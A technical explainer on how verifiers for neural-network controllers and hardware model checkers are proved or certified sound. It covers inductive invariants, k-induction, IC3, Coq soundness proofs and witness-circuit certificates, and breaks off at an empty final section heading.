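# Machine-checked soundness of invariant-checking verifiers for neural-network controllers

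## Background: invariants, verifiers and learned controllers

A neural-network controller is a neural network that reads the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a car, and outputs the next action. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. Uses include cooling towers at CERN and advisory systems for pilots, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification*. These controllers are attractive because they can learn complicated control strategies and still run fast enough for real-time use.

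Training optimises a score, but a good score in the situations tested guarantees nothing about other situations. Control adds the difficulty that an action may cause an accident many steps later, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. For example, a car can be well clear of an obstacle but already moving too fast to stop in time. A guarantee therefore requires reasoning about the closed loop, meaning the controller and the physical system (the plant) acting on each other over time. A verifier is a program that does this reasoning and reports whether the system satisfies a stated property.

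Verifiers are large programs, and their answer of "safe" can be wrong. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small classification networks with 206 planted inputs that break the property under test, hidden well enough that strong search attacks miss them. A correct verifier never returns "verified" on such a case, but three well-established verifiers did. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of its two search modes, returned it for all nine planted cases in a network with an average-pooling layer. A 2023 version of Marabou returned it for 19 of 20 cases in two small vision transformers.

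The pooling error came from a library for computing bounds that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared. The library computed bounds as if every pooling layer's window and stride had the same size, and gave no warning when they differed. Developers had mostly tested verifiers by comparing their results with one another, which cannot reveal a bug that the verifiers share. The library's developers have since fixed the error, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that the field's annual contest adopted a version of the test. The planted networks were classifiers, but *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same α,β-CROWN to learned controllers, so the same worry applies directly to them.

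### Transition systems and inductive invariants

The standard definition of safety in model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software, uses a transition system. A transition system consists of a set of states, a set I of initial states, and a step relation T, where T(s, s') means that the system can move from s to s' in one step. A property P is the set of acceptable states. A state is reachable if some finite sequence of steps leads to it from a state in I. The system is safe if every reachable state is in P.

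*Formalizing the Soundness of the Encoding Methods of SAT-based Model Checking* (Ishii and Fujii, 2020) uses a faulty three-bit shift register as its example. The register's states are the numbers 0 to 7, it starts at any s ≥ 4, each step computes s' = (2s + 1) mod 8, and the safety property is s ≠ 0. From 4 the register moves to 1, then 3, then 7, where it stays. Eight states are few enough to list, and the reachable ones are 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the register is safe.

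Listing states stops working when there are too many of them. The alternative is to find an inductive invariant, a set J of states that meets three conditions:

1. Every initial state is in J.
2. If s is in J and T(s, s') holds, then s' is in J.
3. Every state in J is in P.

These conditions imply safety. Take any reachable state sₙ and a sequence of steps s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ from an initial state s₀. By condition 1, s₀ is in J. By condition 2, whenever sᵢ is in J, so is sᵢ₊₁. By induction on i, sₙ is in J, and by condition 3 it is in P. Since sₙ was an arbitrary reachable state, the system is safe.

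For the shift register, P itself can serve as J, because 2s + 1 is odd and its remainder after division by 8 is also odd, so no step produces 0. This calculation replaces the list. The general proof does not depend on how many states there are or what a state is, so it holds whether a state is three bits or a vector of real numbers. The conditions do become harder to check, especially condition 2. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) identifies it as the most challenging of the three when a neural network takes part in the step.

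A true property is often not inductive on its own. Stanford's *Model Checking* lecture slides give the example of a program that starts with x = 1 and y = 1 and then repeatedly adds x to y and 1 to x. The property y ≥ 1 always holds, but it fails condition 2 because the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies it and the next state has y = 0. Although the program never reaches x = −1, condition 2 covers every state in J, reachable or not. Requiring x ≥ 0 as well makes the property inductive, because adding a non-negative x cannot lower y. Much of the work in modern model checking is finding such additional facts automatically. IC3 builds an inductive invariant from successive over-approximations of the reachable states, while k-induction strengthens the induction hypothesis by assuming P for several consecutive steps.

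### What solvers decide

A verifier usually translates the three conditions into formulas and passes them to a solver. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and decides whether some assignment of values makes it true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also involve integers, real numbers, arrays and the like.

To establish condition 2, the verifier uses a solver to search for a violation, which is a pair of states s in J and s' outside J with T(s, s'). If the solver returns "satisfiable", it can supply the two states, and anyone can check them by substitution. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no violation exists and the condition holds. A "safe" verdict therefore rests on "unsatisfiable" answers, and Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that such an answer, on its own, contains nothing to check.

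A wrong "unsatisfiable" result from a solver can become a false proof. In 2026, Philipp found several such results in widely used solvers. One formula requires a set B that is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, contains 0, and has a union with itself of four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but z3, one of the best-known SMT solvers, returned "unsatisfiable" in its default configuration.

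A solver can record the steps that led to its answer along with the answer itself. Consider four clauses (Philipp's example again): "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", "not x or not y". Suppose x is false. The first clause then requires y and the second forbids it, so x must be true. But if x is true, the third clause requires y and the fourth forbids it, so no assignment satisfies all four clauses. Those two steps, with a note of which clauses each one uses, form a certificate, which is evidence that a separate and much simpler program can check without searching.

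### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if the modelled system is safe whenever the verifier returns "safe". It is complete if it eventually returns "safe" whenever the modelled system is safe. Either property is trivial to achieve without the other, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete.

Practical verifiers for learned controllers deliberately give up some completeness. α,β-CROWN can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and "unknown" is common enough that users must plan for it. Such tools replace the exact set of reachable states or outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set avoids the unsafe region, so does the exact set, but if the larger set touches the unsafe region, the system may still be safe without the tool having shown it.

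Completeness is achievable for finite systems. If such a system is safe, its set of reachable states is an inductive invariant, so a search that keeps making progress must eventually find one. This guarantee doesn't extend to physical systems, which have infinitely many states. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, meaning that no program can decide it in every case.

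A verifier that wrongly returns "safe" may lead to a crash, whereas failing to return "safe" for a safe controller only wastes computing time or leads to a redesign. Soundness is therefore the property people have tried to prove by machine.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program in which a person writes definitions and proofs, often with considerable automation, and the computer checks every step. Examples are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL, Lean and Agda. A comparatively small component, the kernel, does the checking. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the rest of the software needs no trust, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. This design is called the de Bruijn criterion.

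The kernel checks a proof only against the theorem as written, so a wrong definition can still yield a correct proof of the wrong statement. A theorem is worth little if the proof assistant's "multiplication" is not multiplication, or if the equations for the plant are wrong.

Kernels are also software, so they can have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug in a kernel as one that permits a proof of the proposition False, from which every other statement follows. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two such bugs within a week. A researcher had found one of them with the help of an AI model, according to the release note from Lean (2026), and in the second note from Lean (2026) the developers promise to invest in more independent checkers. Exploiting either bug required a program written to deceive the kernel, so the bugs hardly threaten proofs written in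 good faith. Such bugs are not unique to Lean. According to the proof-assistant researcher Mario Carneiro, Lean's designers kept its kernel simple partly because of periodic reports of unsoundness in Rocq's kernel.

The next step is to prove the kernel itself correct. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) reports that the Candle project did this for HOL Light, which has a simpler logic, but that an equivalent for the logics behind Rocq, Lean and Agda was still missing after 30 years of effort. Even without such a proof, a kernel of a few thousand lines that many people scrutinise is much more trustworthy than a solver whose code changes quickly.

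### Three kinds of assurance

"The verifier has a soundness proof" can refer to an algorithm proof, a code proof or a checked certificate, which are quite different things.

An algorithm proof is about the method as a paper would describe it. Ishii and Fujii proved in Coq that a system is safe if the formulas generated by k-induction and a simplified IC3 hold. They left completeness for later and did not verify a production model checker. Their proof rules out a flaw in the reasoning, but not a coding mistake in the program that implements it. The pooling bug was such a mistake. Bounding each layer of a network in turn is a sound method, but the library implemented it wrongly for one type of layer.

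A code proof covers the program that actually runs, but verified programs are slower because the optimisations that make a tool fast also make it hard to reason about. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) describes a verified model checker that ran 10 to 50 times slower than SPIN, a standard unverified tool, and another, for systems with clocks, that had about a tenth of the throughput of its unverified counterpart. Darbari, Fischer and Marques-Silva (2009), in *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving*, note that an early SAT solver with a Coq proof lacked the techniques of modern solvers, and that each new solver, or even a new version of an old one, needs a new proof.

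A checked certificate avoids both problems by leaving the solver unproved. The solver delivers its answer with a certificate, which a separate checker accepts or rejects. The checker can be much shorter than the solver. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) cites an algorithm in the software library LEDA whose description and implementation run to 15 pages, while its checker fits on one. Proving a program that short is feasible, and safer than assuming it is correct, as people used to do. For SAT, Darbari and colleagues wrote a checker in Coq, proved that it never accepts a refutation of a satisfiable formula, and extracted a stand-alone program that works with any solver using the agreed format. The code that reads the input files remained unproved. A verified checker need not be slow, as *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* mentions a later one that is twice as fast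 as the standard unverified checker.

Checking a certificate gives assurance about only one answer. A rejected certificate shows that something went wrong, but not that the answer was false, and checking doesn't help when a solver produces no certificate.

### A controller small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The following controller has one hidden layer with two neurons:

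N(x) = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x)

Its plant has a single number x as its state, which one can picture as a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. In each step the state changes according to

x' = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.4,

where u is the control action and w is a disturbance, such as wind, that may take any value within its limits. The vehicle starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and the safe region is |x| ≤ 1. Left alone (u = 0) the plant is unstable. With w = 0.4 each time, it moves from 0.5 to 1.0 and then to 1.6.

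Setting u = N(x) closes the loop and gives a transition system of the usual form. I is the start region, P is the safe region, and T(x, x') holds if x' = 1.2x + N(x) + w for some permitted w. The disturbance w makes T a relation instead of a function, a case the proof above also covers.

The network has two cases. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so N(x) = −0.7x. If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so N(x) = 0.7·(−x) = −0.7x again. Both neurons together compute a straight line, and the closed loop becomes

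x' = 1.2x − 0.7x + w = 0.5x + w.

Now take J to be the set |x| ≤ 1. The start region lies inside it, and it coincides with the safe region, so conditions 1 and 3 hold. For condition 2, suppose |x| ≤ 1. Then

|x'| ≤ 0.5·|x| + |w| ≤ 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

The next state is also in J, so J is an inductive invariant and the vehicle stays in its lane for as long as the system runs. It is at least 0.1 inside the boundary, and this distance is the margin of the invariant.

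Small changes to the example show that the proof depends on both the plant and the network. If the network stays the same but the plant's 1.2 becomes 2, then from x = 0.5 with w = 0.4 the next state is 1.0 − 0.35 + 0.4 = 1.05, which is unsafe. This is why tools that verify a network in isolation cannot establish that a control system remains safe over time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, makes this point about its own field. If the original plant is kept but both of the network's 0.7s are reduced to 0.5, the state can go from 0.5 to 0.75, to 0.925 and then to 1.0475, so the controller is unsafe, although the state does not become unsafe until the third step.

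The original system also shows the advantage of an invariant over computing the reachable states step by step. After n steps, those states fill the interval |x| ≤ 0.8 − 0.3·0.5ⁿ, which keeps growing towards 0.8 without reaching it, so an exact search would never finish. If the search rounds each bound up to the next tenth, it gets 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 again. The last step adds no new states, so |x| ≤ 0.8 is also an inductive invariant. Kresse and colleagues use the same stopping rule to certify a controller for unlimited time. The rule can fail on harder systems, where the over-approximation may grow with every step until it touches the unsafe region. Daggitt and colleagues observe that tools which propagate sets through the network and plant together usually give guarantees only for a bounded period.

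This arithmetic treats x, 0.7 and 1.2 as exact real numbers. A processor that stores them in binary floating point has to round 0.7 and 1.2, and the margin of 0.1 is the room available for such errors.

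## How k-induction and IC3 were proved sound in a proof assistant

The invariant |x| ≤ 1 for the lane-keeping controller was easy to guess, but the invariants that larger systems need usually aren't. k-induction and IC3 are the best-known methods that let a program prove safety without an invariant from the user. Both come from hardware verification, where a state is a string of bits and a circuit computes the next state. The reasoning behind them is short enough to follow in full. Ishii and Fujii's Coq proofs of it run to a few hundred lines each, but they cover less than the phrase "proved sound" suggests.

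### k-induction

Where ordinary induction assumes P for one state, k-induction assumes it for several in a row. In the form that Ishii and Fujii use, it has a bound k ≥ 0 and two parts:

- Base case: P holds in every state that the system can reach from an initial state in at most k steps.
- Step case: on every path s₀ → s₁ → … → sₖ₊₁, starting from any state at all, if P holds in s₀, …, sₖ, then P holds in sₖ₊₁.

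The base case and the step case each involve a fixed number of states, so a solver can decide them. If the base case fails, the solver has found a real path to an unsafe state. If only the step case fails, the model checker increases k and tries again. With k = 0 the method is ordinary induction, which is enough for the three-bit shift register because its property is already inductive.

A slightly larger example shows what the extra assumptions are good for. Gurfinkel and Ivrii, in *K-Induction without Unrolling*, use a system with four bits x, a, b and c, which all start at 1. In each step

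- x' = (not x) or a or b or c
- a' = a or b
- b' = c
- c' = 0

and the safety property is x = 1. Writing a state as the four bits in order, the system goes from 1111 to 1110 to 1100 and stays there, so it is safe. But the property is not inductive: 1000 satisfies it, and the next state is 0000.

For a' and b' both to be 0, the bits a, b and c must all have been 0, so the state before 1000 was either 0000 or 1000. Since 1000 leads to 0000, the earlier state must have been 0000, which is unsafe. So no path has two safe states in a row followed by an unsafe one, and k-induction succeeds with k = 1.

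For some safe systems, this method fails for every k. Suppose a system starts in state A and stays there, while an unreachable state B can step either to itself or to an unsafe state C. Whatever k is, the path B → B → … → B → C meets the assumptions of the step case and violates its conclusion. Considering only loop-free paths, on which no state occurs twice, solves this problem. The longest such path that reaches C through safe states only is B → C, so k = 1 is then enough.

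Gurfinkel and Ivrii note that k-induction is complete when restricted to loop-free paths, meaning that every true property is provable for some k. This holds because a loop-free path cannot be longer than the number of states, so the argument does not apply to a plant with real-valued states, which has infinitely many states.

### IC3

The formula for k-induction contains a copy of the step relation for every step, so large values of k are expensive. IC3 asks the solver about one step at a time. It maintains a sequence of frames F₀, F₁, …, where F₀ is the set of initial states and each Fᵢ contains at least every state reachable in i steps or fewer. The frames start out much too large, and the algorithm trims them:

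1. It searches the last frame for a state with an unsafe successor.
2. If it finds one, it asks whether that state has a predecessor in the frame before. If so, the predecessor becomes the new target, one frame earlier. A chain of targets that arrives at an initial state is a real counterexample.
3. If there is no predecessor, the target is unreachable within that number of steps, and the algorithm blocks it by removing it from the frame. Removing states singly would take forever on a real circuit, so it generalises, which means that it looks for a short clause excluding the target and many other states too.
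4. When the last frame has no states with unsafe successors left, the algorithm adds a new frame and copies forward every clause that still holds one step later. If two neighbouring frames coincide, it returns "safe".

In the four-bit example, F₁ begins as the set of all states with x = 1. The state 1000 has an unsafe successor. The only initial state is 1111 and its successor is 1110, so 1000 is not reachable in one step and IC3 can block it. The clause "not x, or a, or b, or c" excludes only 1000. Deleting parts of a clause makes it exclude more states. The shortest useful clause, "a", excludes all eight states with a = 0, and it holds initially and after one step.

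The clause "b" also holds initially and after one step. IC3 reaches a correct answer whether it picks "a" or "b", but "b" takes more work. If it picks "a", the clause also holds in F₂, because the bit a stays at 1 forever. The two frames then coincide, and the set of states with x = 1 and a = 1 is an inductive invariant. If it picks "b", it cannot copy the clause forward, because b drops to 0 after two steps. The state 1000 turns up again in F₂, and IC3 has to block it a second time and add another frame.

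On real designs, the choice of clause determines whether the search finishes within the time limit. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives this choice to a language model that can read the hardware design. In one example, two copies of a controller should always finish at the same moment. A conventional IC3 learned that the lowest bit of the first copy's state is 0, which is true after one step but false later. The language model proposed that the two copies are always in the same state. Given an hour for each of 14 benchmarks, the system solved 10, including four that none of three other model checkers could solve.

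A language model may suggest wrong clauses, but these only slow IC3 down. The IC3 core adds a clause to a frame only after a solver confirms that the clause holds initially and still holds after one more step. The soundness of IC3 depends on those checks and on the final comparison of frames, not on the source of the clauses.

### What Ishii and Fujii proved

Ishii and Fujii represent each method as a formula E(I, T, P, k), which collects everything the solver has to confirm. The soundness theorem for a method is

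for all I, T, P and k: if E(I, T, P, k) holds, the system is safe.

The demonstration in the paper uses integers as states, but the proofs work for any type of state with a notion of equality.

Ishii and Fujii prove k-induction sound by considering an arbitrary path of i steps from an initial state. If i is at most k, the base case covers the path. Otherwise they use complete induction, assuming P for every state reachable in fewer than i steps. They split the path into a front part and a tail just long enough for the step case. Every state in the tail except the last is reachable in fewer than i steps and therefore satisfies P. The step case then gives P for the last state.

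On paper, the proof would end here. The Coq proof must also establish that a segment of a path is itself a path, and that the step case, whose states are numbered from 0, applies to the tail, whose states are numbered up to i. Ishii and Fujii built a small library of such facts, which makes up most of the proof text.

The longest part of the proof is a lemma stating that the system is safe if P holds at the end of every loop-free path from an initial state. To prove it, suppose that some path ends in an unsafe state and visits a state twice. Removing the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter path with the same end. In the shift register, for example, 4 → 1 → 3 → 7 → 7 becomes 4 → 1 → 3 → 7. Repeating this eventually produces a loop-free path to the unsafe state, which contradicts the assumption. Coq's logic does not include this kind of proof by contradiction by default, so Ishii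 and Fujii added the law of the excluded middle as an axiom. This law is standard in mathematics, and adding it does not undermine the result.

The k-induction formula as printed allows loops in its step case, and for that version the argument by complete induction works without the lemma. The lemma is needed when the solver checks only loop-free paths, as in two older methods that Ishii and Fujii also verified. Forward search stops once every path of k steps from an initial state repeats a state, which happens at k = 4 for the shift register. Backward search stops once no loop-free path of k steps ends in an unsafe state, which happens at k = 1 for the shift register because no state leads to 0.

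For IC3, Ishii and Fujii leave the algorithm aside and formalise the situation in which it stops. There must be frames that meet five conditions:

- (a) Every frame contains all initial states.
- (b) Every frame lies inside P.
- (c) Each frame is contained in the next.
- (d) For every i up to k, each step from a state in Fᵢ ends in Fᵢ₊₁.
- (e) Fₖ and Fₖ₊₁ contain the same states.

For the shift register, F₀ can be s ≥ 4 and every later frame can be s ≥ 1. With k = 1, all five conditions hold. No state needs to be blocked, since s ≥ 1 is the same as s ≠ 0 for numbers from 0 to 7.

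The proof uses two inductions along a path s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → …. The first shows that sᵢ is in Fᵢ for every i up to k + 1. The base case follows from (a) and the inductive step from (d). The second shows that all later states are in Fₖ₊₁. If sᵢ is in Fₖ₊₁, then by (e) it is also in Fₖ, so by (d) its successor is in Fₖ₊₁. By (b), P therefore holds at every state on the path.

An even shorter proof uses the fact that the frame Fₖ is an inductive invariant. Fₖ contains the initial states by (a), it lies inside P by (b), and by (d) and (e) no step leaves it. The three-condition argument for invariants then shows that P holds in every reachable state. Condition (c) and the earlier frames help the search but are not needed for soundness.

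Gurfinkel and Ivrii give an algorithm that turns a successful k-induction proof for a finite system into an ordinary inductive invariant. For the four-bit system, the invariant is "x = 1 and (a or b or c)". So k-induction and IC3 both establish that an inductive invariant exists.

Ishii and Fujii counted the lines of each proof, but the counts overlap because the proofs share lemmas. The counts for forward search, backward search and k-induction appear to include the loop lemma.

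| What the proof establishes | Lines of Coq | Lines about sequences and paths |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-removal lemma | 352 | 270 |
| Forward search: "safe" is correct | 459 | 348 |
| Backward search: "safe" is correct | 545 | 423 |
| k-induction: "safe" is correct | 607 | 423 |
| IC3: "safe" is correct | 147 | 70 |
| Bounded search: "unsafe" is correct | 14 | 0 |
| IC3: "unsafe" is correct | 74 | 0 |

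IC3 is by far the most complicated of these algorithms to program, but the proof that its "safe" answer is correct is less than a quarter as long as the one for k-induction. Ishii and Fujii say this is because the proof rarely has to mention paths explicitly. It is also shorter because they proved nothing about how IC3 finds its frames.

### What they did not prove

The formula for IC3 begins with "there exist frames such that", so the theorem applies once suitable frames are available. It does not cover the queue of targets, the choice of clauses or the order of the search. A programming mistake that put a wrong clause into a frame would break condition (d), and the Coq development does not rule out such a mistake in an actual model checker. Ishii and Fujii also simplified the stopping rule by comparing only the last two frames, whereas the original algorithm stops as soon as any neighbouring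 pair coincides.

A completeness proof is also missing. It would require showing in Coq that an infinite path through finitely many states must repeat a state, which Ishii and Fujii expected to need more work on the theory of paths. Without a completeness proof, all their theorems could hold for a model checker that runs forever on every input.

The paper uses Coq itself as a working prototype. The user writes I, T and P, picks a method and a value of k, and states as a theorem that the formula holds. A fixed script expands the formula into pieces and sends each one to an SMT solver. This works for k-induction and the two search methods, but not for IC3, because the user would have to supply the frames. Ishii and Fujii left extracting a practical tool to future work.

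The script also has a weak spot, in the line that closes each piece:

`smt solve; apply by_smt.`

The first command sends the statement to a solver and fails unless the solver proves it. The second makes Coq accept the statement. Ishii and Fujii do not explain what by_smt is. They used a plug-in named coq2smt, and the documentation of a closely related plug-in, *coq smt check*, contains the same line and defines by_smt as the axiom "for all propositions P, P".

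By itself, this axiom makes every statement provable, including False. The only protection is that the script calls the solver first. The plug-in's developer, who wrote it for a project on verifying drones and other physical systems, explains in the documentation that the plug-in imports no proofs from the solver, and shows how Coq lists by_smt among the assumptions of any theorem that uses it.

If coq2smt defines by_smt in the same way, as the identical script suggests, each of the prototype's results is only as reliable as the solver. A false "unsatisfiable", like the one z3 returned for Philipp's small set problem, would become a Coq theorem. The general soundness theorems don't depend on the solver, because Ishii and Fujii prove them by induction and call the solver only in the demonstration.

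There are better ways to connect a solver to a proof assistant. *Communication between Coq and SAT/SMT solvers* describes SMTCoq, a plug-in that takes a record of the solver's proof and checks it with a checker verified in Coq. *Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting* presents bv_decide for Lean. It translates statements about machine integers into statements about single bits (bit-blasting) and comes with a proof that covers the whole procedure. Users have to trust Lean's kernel and compiler, but not the solver. With a connection of this kind, the prototype would not need by_smt.

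### Verified model checkers

Proving the reasoning behind k-induction and IC3 sound is routine for someone who knows a proof assistant, but model checkers with verified code are rare, and most of them use other algorithms. Ishii and Fujii wrote in 2020 that they knew of no formally verified model checker based on SAT solving, the family that includes both k-induction and IC3.

The most complete example outside that family dates from 2013 and is still maintained. In *A Fully Verified Executable LTL Model Checker*, Esparza, Lammich and colleagues (2026) verified the code of a checker for linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of infinite runs such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The checker translates the property into an automaton that recognises runs violating it, combines the automaton with the system, and searches the combination for a lasso, which is a path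 that leads into a cycle through a marked state. A lasso is a finite description of an infinite run that violates the property.

The code is more than 4,000 lines of ML, too much to reason about comfortably and directly, so Esparza and colleagues first wrote an abstract version in a few hundred lines of pseudocode that uses mathematical sets. They proved that this version finds a lasso exactly when one exists. They then replaced the sets with efficient data structures, such as balanced trees and arrays, and proved that the resulting program behaves like the abstract one. Isabelle generates the ML code from that program.

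This theorem is much stronger than Ishii and Fujii's because it covers the search as well as the reasoning, and it rules out both missed violations and false alarms. However, it assumes that the system has finitely many reachable states. Esparza and colleagues' checker is slow, but they recommend it as a reference implementation for testing faster tools. For learned controllers, such a reference could expose errors like the pooling bug.

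The verified tool closest to physical systems is a model checker for timed automata, which Wimmer and Lammich presented in 2018. A timed automaton is a finite machine with clocks that all advance at the same rate. Clocks take real values, so there are infinitely many states, but one can group them into finitely many classes that behave alike. According to Ishii and Fujii, Wimmer and Lammich verified both the model checking and this abstraction. Verified code can therefore handle some systems with infinitely many states, but this method depends on the simple behavior of clocks. The speed of a car controlled by a neural network does not change at a fixed rate, and in general no comparable grouping is available for it.

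Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues implemented and verified k-induction in Lean, along with several automata algorithms, in *Certified Decision Procedures for Width-Independent Bitvector Predicates* (2025). They wanted to prove facts about binary arithmetic that hold for numbers of any length, such as x + y = y + x, whether the numbers have 8 bits or 800. Such a fact can be restated as a safety property of a small machine that reads the numbers bit by bit, remembers the carries, and must never find a difference between the two sides. The machine is finite even though the numbers can be arbitrarily long.

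A verified implementation of k-induction now exists inside a proof assistant, for a specialised purpose. Nobody seems to have published a verified implementation of IC3, even though most leading hardware model checkers rely on it.

### The cost of verifying the code

Code size is probably not what stops people from proving such a model checker sound. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that won two tracks of the 2024 hardware model checking competition. Its IC3 engine has 1,686 lines of Rust and its k-induction engine has 244. The whole program has 10,571 lines, including a 2,293-line SAT solver written for IC3. It is larger than the LTL checker, which has 4,000 lines of ML, but of the same order of magnitude.

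As with SAT solvers, the optimisations make the code hard to prove sound. Given an hour for each of 840 benchmark problems, rIC3's IC3 engine solved 606, while the reference implementation by IC3's inventor solved 486. The rIC3 engine solved 564 when Su and colleagues replaced their special SAT solver with a standard one, and 590 when they kept the generalisation strategy fixed instead of adjusting it during the search. A proof of the code would have to cover such optimisations, or the verified program would have to omit them. The proof would also have to cover ABC, a separate program that simplifies each problem before rIC3 tries to solve it.

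These figures also suggest that a verified IC3 could be useful. Even with the standard solver, rIC3 solved 78 more problems than the reference implementation, so a simpler design would still be competitive, at least before counting the slowdown from verified data structures.

Su and colleagues did not try to verify their code. They had a separate program, Certifaiger, check a certificate for every answer.

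Tools for proving ordinary code correct may improve. The usual approach uses a verification-condition generator, a program that turns code and its specification into a list of statements to prove. In a June talk, Lean (2026) lists three such generators for its own system and says the approach "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants. Researchers had already documented this problem for Rocq, and the talk reports it for Lean too.

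AI systems that write proofs could reduce the work of verifying a model checker, since much of the labour in Ishii and Fujii's development is routine bookkeeping about indices. But there seems to be no published case yet of a model checker verified this way, so there is no figure for how much work it would save. The AI work on IC3 from 2026 has focused on improving the search. *Agentic-IC3* uses a language model to suggest clauses. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) uses one to rewrite the heuristics in the model checker's source code. It keeps a change only if the modified program's answers pass independent checks, with an inductive invariant for every "safe" and a replayable path for every "unsafe". People can therefore use those answers without understanding the new code or proving it correct.

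## Checking each answer instead of the whole model checker

Hardware verification now relies on a certificate for each answer and has mostly stopped trying to prove model checkers correct. The search can then be complicated, as long as a simpler program can check the result. SAT solving adopted certificates first. Its competitions have required proofs of "unsatisfiable" answers for almost a decade, and a single invalid proof disqualifies a solver from the main track. The hardware model checking competition made certificates mandatory in 2024.

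One reason for the delay is that "safe" answers are harder to certify than "unsafe" ones. For "unsafe", the model checker outputs a path to a bad state and a simulator replays it. For "safe", the obvious certificate is an inductive invariant, whose three conditions a SAT solver can check. But k-induction does not directly produce an invariant, and the one IC3 produces is often for a simplified circuit. Sindoni, Pasini and colleagues explain in *A Theorem Prover Based Approach for SAT-Based Model Checking Certification* that most model checkers simplify the circuit before they search, for example by merging signals that always agree, treating the first few start-up steps separately, or combining several steps into one if the circuit follows a regular cycle. Showing that the original circuit is safe then takes a further argument.

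### The witness circuit

*Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues) describes a format that covers all these cases. The model checker outputs a second circuit, the witness circuit, which simulates the original and has its own inductive invariant.

A circuit has inputs and latches, which are one-bit memory cells. Each latch has a reset rule for its initial value and a step rule for its next value. Let M be the original circuit with property P, let W be the witness circuit with property P′, and let K be the set of latches they share. R{K} means that the latches in K have initial values according to M, and F{K} means that they follow M's step rules from one state to the next. R′{K} and F′{K} mean the same for W. The five conditions are:

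1. Reset: R{K} implies R′{K}. Initial values of the shared latches in M are also initial values in W.
2. Transition: F{K} implies F′{K}. When the shared latches take a step in M, they also follow the rules of W.
3. Property: P′ implies P.
4. Base: every initial state of W satisfies P′.
5. Step: if a state satisfies P′, so does every state that W can reach from it in one step.

The full definition also includes constraints, which are assumptions about the circuit's surroundings, but they do not change the argument.

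To see why the conditions imply safety, suppose they hold but M is unsafe. Then M has a path from an initial state to a state that violates P. We can extend this path to a path of W. At the start, the shared latches have valid initial values by the reset condition, and we set W's other latches according to their reset rules. At each later step, the shared latches follow W's rules by the transition condition, and we set the other latches according to their rules. The last state violates P, so by the property condition it also violates P′. This is a contradiction, because the base and step conditions make P′ true in every reachable state of W.

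This argument assumes that W's extra latches have initial values. A reset rule may refer to other latches, so the rules could be circular. For example, if p starts as the opposite of q and q starts equal to p, no values satisfy both rules, so W has no initial state. If P′ is also a property that no state satisfies, all five conditions can hold even though M is unsafe. Certifaiger, the program that checks witness circuits, therefore rejects circular reset rules. This extra check takes little compute, and the five conditions are ordinary SAT problems.

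For the four-bit system from the k-induction example, a simple witness circuit keeps the latches x and a with their original rules, turns b and c into inputs that may take any value, and uses IC3's invariant "x = 1 and a = 1" as P′. The shared latches behave identically in both circuits, so the reset and transition conditions hold. P′ implies P, which is x = 1. P′ always holds because both latches start at 1, and while a is 1 the rules "a or b" and "(not x) or a or b or c" both give 1, whatever b and c are. On a large design, a model checker can likewise leave out whole parts of the circuit that the proof does not need.

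### Turning k-induction into ordinary induction

The step case of k-induction refers to several consecutive states, while an invariant refers to one. Yu, Biere and Heljanko, in *Progress in Certifying Hardware Model Checking Results*, handle this by adding memory to the circuit. Their witness runs the original circuit and stores as many of its most recent states and inputs as the step case needs. Each state of this larger circuit contains a short history, so the claim that every stored state is safe and follows from the one before is about a single state, and ordinary induction can prove it.

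In the four-bit system, two consecutive safe states are always followed by a third, so the witness stores two states. If it stores safe states s and t, where t follows s, then t's successor u is also safe. The next stored pair, t and u, is therefore also a pair of consecutive safe states.

At the start there is no history to store, so Yu and colleagues add one bit per stored state to mark which memory slots are in use. P′ constrains only those slots, and if some are still empty, it requires the oldest stored state to be an initial state. While the memory fills up, it therefore holds a short path from an initial state, which the base case of k-induction has already covered. Once the memory is full, the step case applies.

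This witness grows in proportion to the size of the circuit and the number of stored states. Researchers had thought some earlier kinds of certificate were exponentially large. The 2021 version still needed a solver for quantified formulas ("there is an initial value such that …") to check the reset condition. The later ban on circular reset rules made this an ordinary SAT problem too. Other constructions produce witnesses for the common simplifications, so Certifaiger can check the result without knowing which methods the model checker used.

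### Results from the competitions

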